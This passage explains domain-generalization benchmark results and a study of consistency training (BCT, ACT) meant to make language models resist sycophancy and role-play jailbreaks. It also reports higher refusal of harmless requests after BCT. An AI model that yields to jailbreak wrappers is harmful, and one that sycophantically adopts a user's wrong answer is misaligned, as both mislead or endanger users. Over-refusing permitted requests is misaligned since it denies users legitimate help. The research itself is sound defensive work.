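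Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on the seven datasets, and none of them consistently outperformed it on both kinds. The table shows ERM and the algorithms that led on one kind or the other, by score or by average accuracy. RSC discourages a network from relying on its dominant features.

| Method | Average on the four diversity-shift datasets | ColoredMNIST | CelebA | NICO |
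|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| RSC | 71.1% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| MMD | 69.7% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 68.9% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| V-REx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |

Ye and colleagues rank methods by a score that adds one point for each dataset where the method beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error and subtracts one for each where it trails by more than that. RSC and MMD lead on diversity shift, and V-REx and Group DRO lead on correlation shift. But the score can be misleading. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so a 0.1-point lead there counts as much as a 26-point lead on ColoredMNIST. MMD ties for first on diversity shift even though its average accuracy is below ERM's.

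Judging by the accuracies, success against an artificial reversal did not carry over to more realistic ones. IRM and V-REx lead by a wide margin on ColoredMNIST, where Ye and colleagues selected models on the test domain, but neither clearly beats ERM on CelebA or NICO. None of the algorithms tested enforces consistency between an image and its altered copy, so the benchmark does not show whether MBDG or DAIR would do better on these datasets.

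### Matching answers or activations in language models

Developers of language models can also choose between training on altered inputs and penalising differences in behaviour. A user who says "I like answer A" may sway a model towards A even when it would otherwise have answered B. This tendency to agree is called sycophancy. In a jailbreak, a user adds text, such as a role-play, to a harmful request to get the model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the model should respond as if the extra text were absent.

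Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways to achieve this:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's answer to the clean prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts. It covers only the text that both prompts share at the end and uses the original model's activations on the clean prompt as a fixed target.

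BCT has the form of data augmentation, since it trains on altered inputs with a target answer, but it is also close to a consistency penalty. If the target answers are random samples from the original model, the average training loss equals the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the clean prompt to the trained model's predictions on the wrapped prompt, plus a constant. Unlike MBDG, BCT keeps the clean predictions fixed during training, which prevents the model from becoming consistent by giving the same answer to everything.

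A baseline closer to ordinary augmentation used wrapped prompts with answers written by an older model. For sycophancy, the older model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and BCT did better than the baseline on all five models, except for a tie in avoiding sycophancy on the smallest. For jailbreaks, the answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and neither method was consistently better. BCT's advantage may therefore depend on how outdated the baseline's answers are.

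BCT and ACT were about equally effective against sycophancy, but they differed in effectiveness against jailbreaks. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's largest model in the study, averaged over two tests of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
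| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the two harmful sets, BCT reduced the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The tests of harmless requests had only 191 prompts in total, so the 13-point difference between BCT and ACT is uncertain. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data, as developers normally do, would reduce these refusals. Adding ACT to BCT did not improve the results, perhaps because ACT's penalty had a very small weight.

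Penalising differences in activations (ACT) had different effects from penalising differences in answers (BCT). In a sycophancy experiment with another model, BCT increased the distance between activations on the two prompts, while ACT hardly changed the loss that BCT minimises. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts without processing them in the same way.

Irpan and colleagues also estimated what perfect agreement between activations would achieve. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% before. Copying the activations from only one layer raised the rate to 65%. Training the same model with ACT raised it to 64%, less than half the improvement from perfect agreement. ACT may have fallen short partly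 because it matched activations only over the prompts' shared ending.

The sycophancy tests don't show whether a model ignores the user's suggestions or has learned to reject them. In the training prompts, the user always preferred a wrong answer, and the test measured resistance to wrong suggestions. A model could therefore do well by learning that the user's suggestion is usually wrong, just as a ColoredMNIST classifier can do well on the −90% domain by reversing the colour rule. Prompts in which the user suggests the correct answer would distinguish these two behaviours.
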